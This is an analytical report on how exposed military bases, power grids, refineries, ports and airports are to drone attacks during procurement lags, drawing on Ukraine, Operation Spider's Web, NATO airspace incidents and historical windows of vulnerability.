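The findings about radar carry over better. Calcara and colleagues wrote that fire-control radars can track a bird at 15 to 30 kilometres. Most radars at the American bases in the Middle East reached only about six kilometres, but the best, the KuRFS, reached 19. The base at al-Asad had KuRFS radars and flat surroundings, and at one point its defenders stopped 39 drones in a row. So small drones can be detected, but only where the defender has installed a good enough radar.

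Changing a radar's filter helps only if the crew acts on what the radar detects. At Tower 22 in Jordan, the final investigation found that, contrary to some early reports, the radar had picked up the drone, but the crew had dismissed it as too far away, too slow, or perhaps birds or trash.

Calcara and colleagues accepted that large numbers of drones might saturate a modern defence, but had several reasons to doubt it. The first was that jammers, lasers and microwave weapons never run out of ammunition. That remains true in principle, but autonomy has made jamming less effective, and by September 2025 the Pentagon had spent $3.3 billion on directed energy over ten years without bringing one system into full operational use.

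The study also points to guns as a defence. The Russian Pantsir can fire 750 rounds before it reloads, which lasts 18 seconds at 2,500 rounds a minute. If it takes one second to shoot down each drone, it can stop 18. That would defeat many of the raids of the 2010s, and the study cites Russia's success in protecting its Khmeimim air base in Syria from about 60 drone and missile attacks in 2019. Stopping a raid of several hundred drones would require many such guns at each target or along the route, all with crews and ammunition.

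Their third reason was that the defender also benefits from automation. Interceptor drones that steer themselves on the final approach support this, but crews at American bases still had to work through as many as 14 menus and clicks in 1990s radar software before they could fire. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect this one-at-a-time process to fail against larger attacks, let alone swarms. Networked guns could share targets automatically without any defending drones, but they would need much of the coordinating software that a swarm uses.

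The last reason was that cheap drones must trade range against payload, so better protecting critical sites and placing some guns nearby might be enough. The Shahed, however, gets both range and a fairly heavy warhead by giving up speed and agility. Stronger protection helps a command bunker a great deal, but a refinery has too much exposed equipment to cover completely.

The study examined whether drones could get through but deliberately did not compare the costs of attack and defence, because its authors thought such comparisons had serious problems. This is its biggest omission, since a defence can pass the study's test while using up missiles it cannot replace. The authors' arguments about radar, guns and the vulnerability of large drones have held up. Their doubts about saturation are still reasonable for a well-supplied defence of a few sites, but much less so for the defence of a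 whole country.

### Orders and deliveries

The United States was slow to buy weapons for this purpose. Bell (2022) reports in *Countering Swarms*, an article in a US military journal, that for 2021 the Pentagon planned to spend at least $404 million on counter-drone research but at least $83 million on purchases. Bell adds that the defences of the time mainly targeted small numbers of drones that did not act as a swarm. Pettyjohn and Campbell give much larger totals, more than $11 billion for 2018 alone, because they count every system that could help against drones. Patriot systems and their interceptors accounted for $2 billion of that, and a naval missile built to stop ballistic missiles for another $1.3 billion.

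Even after Russia invaded Ukraine, the army bought only 172 Coyotes in 2022 and 203 in 2023. During the attacks of 2023 and 2024, the brigade in the Middle East had to move its Coyotes between bases almost every day. In 2024 the army planned nine new counter-drone batteries, each with 15 to 20 four-missile launchers, so a full battery could fire 60 to 80 missiles before reloading.

In August 2025 the Pentagon set up an army-led task force, JIATF-401, to coordinate counter-drone work across the government. By a year later it had run large technology tests, streamlined safety standards and added to the arsenal. At a meeting that month its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said "I think we've got a ton of work to do" (Vincent, 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*).

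The largest awards came in late September 2026. *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that ten companies received contracts worth up to $4.15 billion for sensors, weapons and command systems. The government firmly committed only $50 million of this, or 1.2%. The rest is a limit on what it may order and depends on Congress, which had not passed a budget for the new year and had extended the old spending levels until mid-December. Officials named no products or delivery dates, though one said that orders through the task force's online marketplace could arrive in less than a month. With earlier awards, the limits totalled more than $5 billion, and the task force expected them to reach $7 billion by the end of October.

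Actual orders have been much smaller. *JIATF-401 Expands C-UAS for USSOUTHCOM* (Vance, 2026) reports that the task force awarded more than $25 million for systems to protect US Southern Command. *JIATF-401 Puts $4.15B of Counter-Drone IDIQs on the Shelf* (2026), published on the industry website Nexithon Technologies, reports that the manufacturer SRC announced a first order under the new contracts on 6 October, for $10.24 million of radars. It also reports that roughly $500 million of radar work had "moved" by the next day, but it is unclear whether that means orders or another upper limit. A few days earlier, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had issued a directive to speed up counter-drone work (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

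European governments have also moved slowly. In February 2024 Germany ordered 19 Skyranger vehicles, which carry a 30 mm gun with airburst ammunition. One was a prototype, and the others were due from about 2027. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed a shared drone defence that would be partly working by the end of 2026 and fully working a year later. Bronk's squadron was still a proposal a year after the Dutch F-35s shot down drones over Poland.

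### What holds these defences back

Governments can already buy or build guns, guided rockets, armed training aircraft and shelters, none of which requires a lead in drone technology. The obstacles are late orders, small stocks, too few trained crews, outdated command software and the number of sites to protect. Domestic law can also restrict defenders. Bell warned in 2022 that the American military lacked clear authority to act against a drone before it reached a base, and that local police who disabled one risked breaking laws written to protect aircraft.

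Lasers and microwaves don't depend on better drones either, but they need more development or more convincing tests before defenders can rely on them against large attacks. Until then, many drones arriving together will remain a serious problem for any site with only a few guns. More guns or interceptors could solve the problem at one site, but the cost grows with each additional site defended.

The Pentagon ordered defences late and in small quantities, so its unprotected bases are evidence of slow buying more than of a technical gap. We therefore cannot tell from American experience how long a government that acted early would take to equip its sites. No country has tried to equip all its important sites before an attack, so it is still unclear whether the number of sites alone would cause a long delay.

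## Which assets would be exposed, and for how long?

A period of exposure would probably begin unnoticed. An attacker fields a faster drone or launches many more of the old kind, and defences that used to stop most attacks start letting more through. Commanders need time to recognise this, because a few bad nights may be due to weather or luck. They then move their best equipment to the sites they value most, such as the capital and the main air bases. Factories start making a defence that works against the new attack, and those sites receive it first. Other sites stay exposed until production catches up.

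Exposure therefore ends at different times in different places. In Ukraine, some units stopped about 80% of jet-powered drones more than a month before the country as a whole did. Defending a capital well can even put a provincial substation at greater risk, because the attacker will look for easier targets.

Exposure also differs by country. A drone aimed at western Ukraine has to cross hundreds of kilometres of defended territory, but Vilnius is about 30 kilometres from Belarus, a ten-minute flight for an ordinary Shahed. Romania has a drone alert every two days, although the Baltic states get most of the attention, according to Voxeurop's *An alert every two days*. Countries often buy defences from the same manufacturers, so those that order late may have to wait behind those that ordered early.

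Assets can become exposed again whenever the attacker changes its methods. Justin Bronk, who proposed the squadron of jet trainers for RUSI, warns that if NATO could intercept only propeller-driven drones, Russia could send jet-powered ones, or fly at night and in bad weather. A second period of exposure should be shorter than the first if the defender can keep its radars, crews and command system and replace only the interceptors.

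### What is hardest to protect or replace

An asset's exposure matters more if the asset can't be moved or sheltered and if repairs are slow, so value alone is a poor guide. An air force can fly an aircraft to another base or park it under concrete, but a refinery can't be moved and is mostly in the open. The repair times below are rough and, except for airports, are for attacks that damage major equipment.

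| Asset | What its loss costs | Can the owner move or shelter it? | Time to repair or replace | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked military aircraft | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars each | Yes, both | Years, or never if production has ended | Air defences at main bases, but many aircraft stand in the open |
| Power grid | Electricity for homes, industry and hospitals | Cannot move, but walls and nets help | Days for a line, often more than a year for a large transformer | Little in most countries |
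| Refinery | Fuel and export income | Cannot move, and only parts fit under cover | Weeks to months | Strong at some Russian sites, little in most countries |
| Ports and ships | Trade and higher insurance premiums | Ships can move, ports cannot | Days to months | Naval escorts for a few ships |
| Airport | Hundreds of flights a day | No | Hours after a closure without damage | Drone detectors at some, few weapons |
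| Air-defence radar | Warning for everything it watches | Many can move | Months to years | Often good, but armed forces have few spares |
| Large data centre | Billions of dollars of equipment, and its customers' services | The building cannot move, but data often can | Months or longer | Guards and fences, rarely air defence |

Power grids are probably in the worst position. They have thousands of sites, and a large transformer can take so long to replace that the damage outlasts the period of exposure. Utilities can recover much sooner if they keep spare transformers, which they can buy before anyone has developed a better defence.

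A defence that shoots down most drones may not be enough to protect refineries and factories. Plichta's *Precise mass in action* found that Ukraine's one-way attack drones imposed severe costs on Russia between June 2022 and January 2025, although air defences could shoot them down.

Ships can move, but moving doesn't protect them much in a small sea. Ukraine began a campaign against Russian and Russian-linked vessels on 6 July 2026, mainly in the Sea of Azov. By 13 July its drones had struck more than 100 of them, including tankers, tugboats and ferries, according to ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026).

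Losing a radar exposes everything that relied on it for warning. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that radars are too expensive to buy in large numbers and that they reveal their positions when they transmit. They recommend more passive sensors, which are harder to find because they only listen or watch.

Many companies can switch to copies of their data and software at another site if a data centre fails. A very large centre that trains AI models is harder to replace, because few others have as many suitable chips.

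### Operation Spider's Web

Aircraft are easy to shelter, but only where shelters have already been built. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers and other aircraft parked in the open at Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the operation involved 117 small piloted drones and five bases, though the attack on one base failed because munitions exploded on the way. Trucks had carried the drones close to the bases, so Russian air defences had almost no time to react. President Zelensky said the planning had taken "a year, six months, and nine days", according to another report by Janes.

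The losses are disputed. The security service claimed 41 aircraft. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported a NATO estimate of 10 to 13 destroyed. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported that analysts had found 15 destroyed aircraft in satellite images and up to 23 affected in drone footage. Janes compared video with satellite images from before and after the attack and counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Janes's count is probably the best, because it separates confirmed damage from possible damage. Estimates of the damage range from the $2 billion a source gave the BBC to the security service's $7 billion.

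It is also unclear how much the attack weakened Russia's bomber force. Eleven of the 12 destroyed aircraft were bombers. That is 9% of the 129 bombers Janes had listed, whereas Ukraine claimed to have hit 34% of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. But some of the listed bombers may not have been able to fly. Seven of the destroyed bombers were Tu-95MSs, of which Janes had listed 55. Ukrainska Pravda's *A dying breed* (2025) gives lower estimates of 36 in service and 26 operational. If all seven could fly, Russia lost 13%, 19% or 27% of its Tu-95MSs, depending on the estimate. Russia no longer produces them and lacks the industry to replace them quickly, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*.

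Pilots controlled the drones from far away, and none of these accounts describes drones that coordinated with each other, so the drones were not a swarm. The security service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to finish their missions along a route planned in advance. CSIS thinks AI probably helped the pilots aim but found no public confirmation that any drone attacked autonomously.

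After the attack, one commentator asked what would stop China from doing the same to American air bases. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the question in *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (2025) and compared $35,000 worth of drones with $7 billion of damage. The attack was very cheap for what it achieved, but this comparison exaggerates the attacker's advantage. CSIS puts the price of each drone at $600 to $1,000, so 117 drones would have cost $70,000 to $117,000. The $7 billion is Ukraine's own figure, and the comparison leaves out 18 months of work by an intelligence service.

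Hangars, which engineers have known how to build for decades, might have saved these aircraft. If Russia had started building hangars when Ukraine started planning the attack, it could probably have sheltered many of the bombers in time. Russia stayed exposed for as long as it did because it had not expected such an attack, and better defensive technology, such as a faster interceptor, would not have helped. Other countries may be in the same position without knowing it. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that in June 2025 Israel also used small drones to damage large, undefended weapons in Iran.

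### Drones over NATO countries

NATO countries have faced a milder form of exposure, mostly without explosions. On the night of 9 September 2025, up to 24 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and Dutch fighters took off to meet them. On 22 September, Copenhagen Airport closed for four hours after reports of drones, and the closure disrupted 190 flights. Incidents affected five Danish airports within 48 hours.

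Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn (2026), in *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, collected 144 suspected drone sightings between August 2024 and February 2026 for the International Institute for Strategic Studies. They left out those they attributed to hobbyists or to the war in Ukraine. About 48% were over military sites, 26% over ports, energy plants and other infrastructure, and 18% over civilian airports. Germany had 58 and Belgium 25. Sightings averaged 22.5 a month from September to December 2025, up from four a month before that, which leaves only a handful for January and February 2026.

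Edwards and colleagues conclude that Russia very probably ran a surveillance campaign over Europe and probably launched some of the drones from ships. They do not claim that every sighting was Russian or even a drone. The Dutch news outlets Trouw and Dronewatch examined 61 sightings from autumn 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. Edwards and colleagues reply that this is to be expected in countries that are poor at detecting small drones. But mistaken sightings would also go unconfirmed, so the high proportion of unconfirmed sightings supports neither side.

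The better evidence comes from a few individual cases. Danish police confirmed up to 20 large drones over the port of Køge in January 2025. In February 2026 the Swedish military concluded that a drone near a French aircraft carrier had come from a Russian spy ship. *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe* (Burrows, 2026) reports that Sweden is the only country to have blamed Russia directly. President Vladimir Putin has denied that Russia is sabotaging Europe.

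An airport can lose as much from a false alarm as from a real drone, because it closes in either case. In RUSI's *Is Copenhagen drone incursion further evidence of Russian interest in allied airspace?* (2025), Robert Tollast explained that defenders can't jam drones there without disrupting civilian communications, and that shooting at unidentified aircraft near populated areas is unrealistic. Airports can close even where air defences are strong. A Ukrainian drone attack shut Moscow's airports for hours in June 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1580* (2026). Luxembourg's airport halted flights that September after detecting drones nearby, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *Luxembourg Airport halted operations after unauthorized drones were detected* (2026) reported. Better identification would probably shorten such closures more than better interceptors would.

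The incidents near Russia, Belarus and Ukraine have become more dangerous. In September 2026, Lithuania said it had found explosives on a drone that NATO jets had shot down (Nerozzi, 2026, *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe*). In October, *Russian Strikes Rise Across NATO’s Eastern Flank* (Ljunggren, 2026) described a growing number of attacks by Russian drones and saboteurs from the Baltic to the Black Sea.

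Defenders have had mixed results. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) describes a November night when NATO fighters failed to destroy a drone over Lithuania while border forces dealt with three other drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons from Belarus. On 27 November Latvia sent fighters and an interceptor drone after an intruder. The interceptor returned, but the military did not establish where the intruder had come from or whether it had been destroyed, according to Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026).

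These incidents involved a few drones at a time, against countries with some of the best air forces in the world. NATO has aircraft that can shoot down a Geran, so the main problems are detection, identification, legal authority and a shortage of cheap interceptors. In a war the legal restrictions would be looser, but many more drones would arrive.

### Six weeks into a war over Taiwan

Pettyjohn and Campbell used a tabletop exercise to explore how exposure might develop in a long war. It began 42 days into a war over Taiwan, when both the United States and China had used up most of their long-range missiles and the Americans were short of long-range interceptors. The exercise assumed that China still had plenty of drones, which is plausible because the Chinese military ordered a million one-way attack drones in 2024 for delivery by 2026. The American side had guns with improved ammunition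 and limited numbers of lasers, microwave weapons, jammers and interceptor drones.

Three teams of players planned the defence of marines on Yonaguni and of air bases on Mindanao, and the organisers presented three attacks on each island. The attacks on Mindanao used only 20, 40 and 30 drones and missiles, but its scattered bases were harder to cover than Yonaguni because most of the defences had a short range and each base needed a complete set.

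Pettyjohn and Campbell expect most such attacks to suppress American forces rather than destroy them. Troops who have to shelter or defend their base can't carry out their own attacks. Repeated raids would also use up interceptors, and the United States would have to send replacements hundreds of miles under attack. A base could become more exposed every week even if the Chinese drones never improved. The exposure would then end when supplies arrived or China ran short of drones. A new defensive weapon would help only if the United States could deliver it to the base.

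The exercise does not show how likely this is, because its organisers decided what each side would have and made their own estimates of the imagined Chinese drones' ranges. A larger American stock of short-range defences could have produced a different result.

### What an 18-month lag means

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the attack is improving. If attacking capability grows by a factor of g each year, and the defence can handle only the attack of L years ago, then

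gap = g^L

If capability doubles every year, a defence that lags by 18 months faces an attack 2.8 times as strong as the one it was built for. At 20% growth a year, the attack is only 1.3 times as strong.

| Yearly growth in attacking capability | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 18 months | Gap after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 32 |

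Suppose capability means the number of drones in a raid, and a site can stop 100. After 18 months it would face 131 drones at the slower rate and 283 at the faster one, so 31 or 183 would get past. The site could perhaps stop the extra 31 by borrowing interceptors from its neighbours.

Russia's drone launches have grown unevenly. Weekly launches rose almost eightfold in the roughly six months to March 2025, but monthly launches rose by only about 20% between December 2025 and October 2026. But the number of jet-powered drones more than doubled between July and October, so total launches would have badly understated how much harder the attack had become to stop.

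A long lag can also make new equipment obsolete before it arrives. The European Parliament has warned that slow procurement and testing could do this to the EU's drone defences, according to Edwards and colleagues.

### Four hundred sites

The defender must also equip every site, which takes time even if the attack does not change. If N sites each need k weapons, and factories make P weapons a year, covering all the sites takes

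T = N × k / P

In an example with invented numbers, a country has 400 important sites, each site needs ten guns or interceptor launchers, and factories deliver 800 of these weapons a year. Covering every site would take five years, plus the time before the first delivery.

| Change to the example | Time until every site has what it needs |
|---|---|
| None | 5 years |
| Production grows by 50% a year | 2.7 years |
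| Each site needs only five weapons | 2.5 years |
| A tenth of the weapons break down or are lost each year | About 7 years |
| Each site needs 20% more weapons every year | Never |
| Production grows by 50% and needs by 20% a year | 4.1 years |

If needs grow by 20% a year and production stays constant, the share of needed weapons that the defender has peaks at 40% after about five and a half years, then falls. A government that places one large order and then stops expanding production could end up in this position.

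Covering the most valuable sites first shortens the time they are exposed. If 40 of the 400 sites account for half of the total value, the defender can protect that half in six months, though the rest takes another four and a half years. Spare transformers, concrete walls and nets can also help by reducing the number of weapons each site needs, and halving that number saves as much time as doubling production.

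The attacker also needs time. An attacker with enough drones to attack ten sites a night can't exploit 360 gaps at once, though it can choose among them.

### How AI progress could change the delay

Rapid AI progress could make the same lag more harmful. At 20% growth a year, an 18-month lag leaves a 1.3-fold gap. If AI raised growth to 100% a year, the defender would have to cut its lag to less than five months to keep the gap that small.

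AI could also help the defender. Reliable autonomy would let each Ukrainian crew handle several interceptors, and many interceptors already in stock could run the software if they had suitable cameras and computers. Pettyjohn and Campbell also want AI to combine data from different sensors and help crews choose weapons. They think accurate long-range passive sensors, which need a great deal of computing, could shift the competition in favour of defence.

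Attackers can update their software just as quickly, and autonomy can suddenly make a jammer useless. The defender would then need more guns or interceptors, and AI can speed up designing them much more than building factories or delivering radars. AI progress would therefore probably lengthen exposure for a country that relies mainly on jamming, and shorten it for one that has plenty of interceptors but too few pilots.

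### Signs that exposure is growing or shrinking

A rise in leakage is the clearest sign of growing exposure, particularly when raids are no larger and cross the same territory. An attacker doing at least as much damage with fewer drones is also a bad sign, since it could be saving the rest for a larger attack. Falling interceptor stocks can be an earlier sign, because a country that fires interceptors faster than its factories replace them is becoming more exposed even if its interception rate is still high.

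Exposure is shrinking if fewer drones get through while the attacker launches as many as before. Deliveries of defensive systems are better evidence than contracts, and it matters whether the systems reach ordinary substations and ports or only the capital. Insurance premiums for ships and refineries may also fall as their owners' losses decline, though premiums could fall for other reasons, such as a ceasefire.

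NATO began to change its air-defence plans in September 2026 (Altman, 2026, *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense*). New plans can help countries share the aircraft and radars they already have, but they do not add interceptors. Even when the EU's shared drone defence is complete, it will have no authority over ships that launch drones from international waters, so it can act only once the drones enter European airspace.

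## Would a period of exposure make war more likely?

Exposure lets an attacker do damage, but whether it also gives anyone a reason to start a war depends partly on how many countries are exposed. If one country fields an effective swarm before its rivals do, only the rivals are exposed. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, treats such a lead as a change in the balance of power, and the leading country may want to attack before it loses that lead. If two rivals both have swarms and neither can stop the other's, the technology itself favours attack, and each may strike because it fears that the other is about to.

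### Arming for safety

No authority can enforce promises between countries, so even countries that want only to be safe can end up arming against each other. This is called the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, who said that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. That was true, but the British often overlooked that their navy could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade.

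Long-range drones bought to deter a neighbour create the same problem. How far the competition goes depends on how much each side must spend to feel safe again. If one country spends $100 million on drones, and each response costs half as much as the purchase that provoked it, total spending adds up to $200 million. If each response must instead be 20% larger than the last purchase, the first five purchases cost $744 million and spending keeps rising. Interceptors are cheap enough to keep one site in the first situation against slow drones, but a defender with hundreds of sites could face the second.

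Exposure also gives a country less time to think before it acts, and its neighbours know this. Jervis argues that countries able to survive a surprise attack need not act on the first ambiguous sign of danger, because they can still mobilise once the other side's intentions are clear.

### Using a lead before it disappears

Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, calls an approaching shift in power a window. A country with a fading chance to attack has a window of opportunity, and one whose defences are about to become inadequate has a window of vulnerability. A period of exposure can produce both. A country may want to destroy a rival's swarm before it is ready. Once the swarm is ready, the rival may want to use it before the country's defences arrive.

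Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly to act before a large purchase of Czech arms made Egypt stronger. In September 1941 Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of Japan's naval staff, said that Japan had a chance of winning a war then but was getting weaker while its enemy got stronger. States don't always attack when they have a temporary advantage, a question Richard Ned Lebow examined in *Windows of opportunity* (1984). In 1905 Germany could have fought France while France's ally Russia was losing a war against Japan, but it stayed at peace.

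Leaders who think war is coming anyway have much stronger reasons to attack early. Suppose a country values complete victory at 1 and continued peace at s, and any war would cost it c. Its chance of winning is p now and r after the shift, and it believes there is a probability q that war will come later if it waits. Attacking now is worth p − c. Waiting is worth q(r − c) + (1 − q)s. Attacking now looks better if

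q > (s − p + c) / (s − r + c)

The table uses invented values, with s at 0.5 and p at 0.7.

| Cost of war (c) | Chance of winning later (r) | How likely later war must seem before attacking now looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 97% |

A larger shift in power lowers the threshold, and a more damaging war raises it. In the last row, where the losses from war are ten times the value of victory, only a leader who is almost certain of a later war would attack.

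German leaders in 1914 came close to that certainty. Russia was due to complete a large expansion of its army in 1917, and Van Evera cites General Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, who argued in July 1914 that Germany would never have a better chance. Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, chancellor when the war began, conceded in 1918 that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war. The Russians knew that some Germans wanted to fight early. A Russian general later gave this as a reason for mobilising so quickly, so the window pushed both sides towards war.

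Windows also make it harder to settle a dispute. An exposed country might offer concessions to avoid an attack, but it could withdraw them once its defences were ready, so the attacker would have little reason to trust the offer. Van Evera thinks this can cause wars even between countries that could agree on terms. Leaders in a hurry also overlook solutions. In the first three days of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, most of President Kennedy's advisers found the case for an air attack compelling. The terms that ended the crisis took more than a week to emerge.

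A lead in drones may not last long enough to justify a war. Ukraine needed 12 to 18 months to recover from Russia's mass launches, and planning Operation Spider's Web alone took about 18 months. A country that began preparing an invasion when it noticed its lead could lose that lead before it was ready to attack. But a country already at war, or with its forces in position, could use a lead of even a few months.

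### Striking first in a crisis

The side whose position is getting worse has the incentive to attack preventively. When either side would gain by attacking first, each has a reason to pre-empt, which means attacking because it expects the other to attack soon.

Egypt and Israel were in roughly this position in June 1967. Israel struck first and destroyed 66% of Egypt's air force, losing 10% of its own smaller one. Egyptian officers had expected to lose 20% at most. Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, had argued that the first shot would decide which side suffered the heavier casualties. Israel still waited three weeks after the crisis began, and spent one of them seeking American approval. Egypt later built concrete shelters for its aircraft, and Israel could not repeat the attack in 1973.

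Van Evera argues that striking first pays off only if four conditions hold. The attacker must achieve surprise, and the strike must change the ratio of forces. The new ratio must then affect who can conquer whom, and the gains must outweigh the anger the attack provokes. Drones can meet the first two conditions against aircraft parked in the open. The last two are harder to meet. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor was a tactical success, but it brought a much stronger country into the war against Japan.

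Pre-emptive wars are rare. Van Evera reports that Dan Reiter found only three among 67 wars since 1815, or about 4%. Van Evera uses a somewhat different definition and thinks that three major wars are enough to worry about. He also finds that leaders have imagined an advantage in moving first much more often than they have had one. If he is right, two countries with swarms could be in danger even if each overestimated how well the other's swarm would work.

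### Attacks that nobody admits to

An attacker that expects to avoid blame has less reason to fear retaliation. On 14 September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq and another oil site, temporarily halving the country's oil production. The Houthis claimed responsibility, and Iran denied involvement. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, but neither attacked it in response. Doubt about who launched the weapons was probably one reason, along with fear of a larger war.

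Doubt can also lead to war with a country that did nothing. After an explosion sank the American battleship Maine in Havana harbour in 1898, a naval inquiry blamed a mine and many Americans blamed Spain. The United States was at war with Spain within ten weeks of the explosion. An investigation published in 1976 concluded that the cause was probably a fire inside the ship.

A large drone attack would be harder to disguise, because hundreds of drones leave wreckage, need launch sites and usually come from a country with an obvious motive. The problem is therefore greatest for small attacks and for drones that go astray, like the Ukrainian drones that Russian jamming probably diverted into Latvia. Bell warned in 2022 that a fully autonomous swarm might also do something its owner did not expect and provoke a counterattack that nobody wanted. No such case is known, and a government could reduce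 the risk by limiting where its drones may fly and what they may attack.

### Three periods of feared exposure

Germany decided in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the programme, expected the fleet to pass through a "danger zone" in which it was large enough to alarm Britain but too weak to survive a British attack. German officers feared that Britain would repeat its 1807 attack on Copenhagen, when it bombarded the city and took the Danish fleet. Their fear had some basis, because Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested such an attack on the German fleet to King Edward VII, who told him he must be mad. In early 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in Kiel.

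Germany was exposed because the Royal Navy was far stronger, but Britain never attacked. It built more battleships, brought more of its fleet home and settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia. Germany still had not caught up when war came in 1914. Jervis notes that neither navy tried to open that war with a surprise attack, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it impossible to destroy a fleet in harbour. Those defences were cheaper than battleships, and they protected the German fleet even though it was weaker than the British one.

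The Soviet lead in missiles that Americans feared in the late 1950s, known as the missile gap, was mostly imaginary. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, some official estimates predicted that it would have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, fewer than the United States. American bombers were vulnerable, because a surprise attack could have destroyed the limited number of bases where they were kept, but the Soviet Union had too few missiles to exploit this weakness. The US Air Force put about a third of its bombers on 15-minute alert, and the first American submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960.

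The Soviet Union did not attack, but the fear of a missile gap still had consequences. The United States built far more missiles than its rival, then announced its lead in October 1961. Many historians think Soviet leaders put missiles in Cuba the next year partly to make up for their own inferiority, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. The United States' mistaken belief that it was exposed may thus have helped to create a real period of exposure for the Soviet Union.

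The fear returned in the late 1970s. The Soviet Union now had 308 very large missiles that could each carry about ten accurate warheads, or roughly 3,000 warheads. Aiming two at each of the roughly 1,050 American missile silos would take about 2,100. Some American analysts warned of a "window of vulnerability" from about 1979, in which the Soviet Union could destroy the silos and dare the president to retaliate. Ronald Reagan made the window an issue in the 1980 election. The Carter and Reagan administrations proposed several ways to protect a new missile, the MX, including a plan to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters, but none won lasting support.

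In 1983 a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, concluded that considering the silos alone was misleading, because bombers and submarines would survive an attack on them. The Soviet Union also could not easily destroy silos and bombers together. If it launched its accurate land-based missiles first, the bombers would have up to half an hour to take off. If it first attacked the bomber bases with missiles from nearby submarines, the explosions would warn the United States before the land-based missiles reached the silos. The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos and developing a smaller missile with one warhead. Congress eventually paid for 50 MXs, and the silos that held them were as exposed as before.

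The silos were probably exposed in theory, but nobody acted on it, and the alarm ended mainly because people found a better way to judge the whole force. A country with exposed refineries could likewise misjudge its safety by looking only at those refineries, when it may also have fuel reserves, other suppliers and forces that can retaliate.

None of the three feared attacks happened, which suggests that exposure by itself rarely causes war. These cases are a somewhat biased sample, though, because people remember them as false alarms. Russia's expansion of its army before 1914 also created a period of exposure that its enemies could exploit, and it helped to cause a world war. The difference may be that Germany's leaders expected to fight Russia sooner or later and believed they could win quickly.

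### Reasons to expect no war

Retaliation can deter an attack that the defender can't stop. The Baltic states have few defences against a mass drone attack, but Russia would risk war with the whole of NATO by launching one. Incidents short of open attack carry less risk and have become more common. Deterrence is weaker for a country without strong allies or long-range weapons of its own. A country also can't fully rely on long-range weapons that are themselves exposed to attack.

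Drones also rarely take territory on their own. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present, but such reports are rare. A government that wants land still needs troops to take and hold it. Bombing alone sometimes forces concessions. NATO's 78-day air campaign in 1999 ended with Yugoslav forces leaving Kosovo, though NATO was far stronger and was also considering an invasion. Most countries that suffer heavy bombing fight on, as Britain did in 1940 and Ukraine has since 2022.

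Fearon goes further and argues that an advantage for attack can discourage war. In his account, European wars between 1648 and 1789 were frequent, long and indecisive, which suggests that defence was strong. Between 1815 and 1914 they were rarer, shorter and more decisive. He thinks they became rarer partly because leaders risked more. A ruler can fight for a border province with little fear of losing the capital when defence is strong, but may win or lose everything when attack is strong. That risk can deter even greedy rulers, who usually want to stay in power.

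The evidence is mixed, as Fearon says. Neighbours fight far more often than distant countries do, and the major powers have been at peace with each other since they acquired nuclear weapons. Both facts fit the usual view that war is more likely when attack has the advantage, because distance and nuclear weapons favour defence. The long peace after 1815 may also owe a good deal to diplomacy.

Fearon's argument is less reassuring about drones than about armies, because it depends on the danger that a victorious army will depose the leader who started the war. Drones that can burn refineries but can't take a capital create little such danger. *Swords and Shields* adds that autonomous weapons put fewer soldiers at risk, which could reduce the losses a leader expects from starting a war. A leader might therefore expect a long-range drone campaign to bring few losses and little risk of being deposed.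 The main deterrent is then retaliation against the leader's own refineries.

### Nuclear forces

Drones can already reach some nuclear forces. The aircraft Ukraine destroyed in Operation Spider's Web included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar that detects incoming missiles, at Armavir in southern Russia. Mobile missile launchers are lightly armoured and depend on hiding, so drones that could search large areas would threaten them too. Silos are much safer because they are designed to withstand nearby nuclear explosions.

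Submarines in port are exposed, but at sea they are out of reach of anything like today's attack drones. *Swords and Shields* considers whether huge networks of sensors and uncrewed vehicles might one day find them all, and suggests that it would not be so simple. The attacker would have to process the data from the whole network and then reach every submarine. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969, so destroying everything in its ports would not disarm the country.

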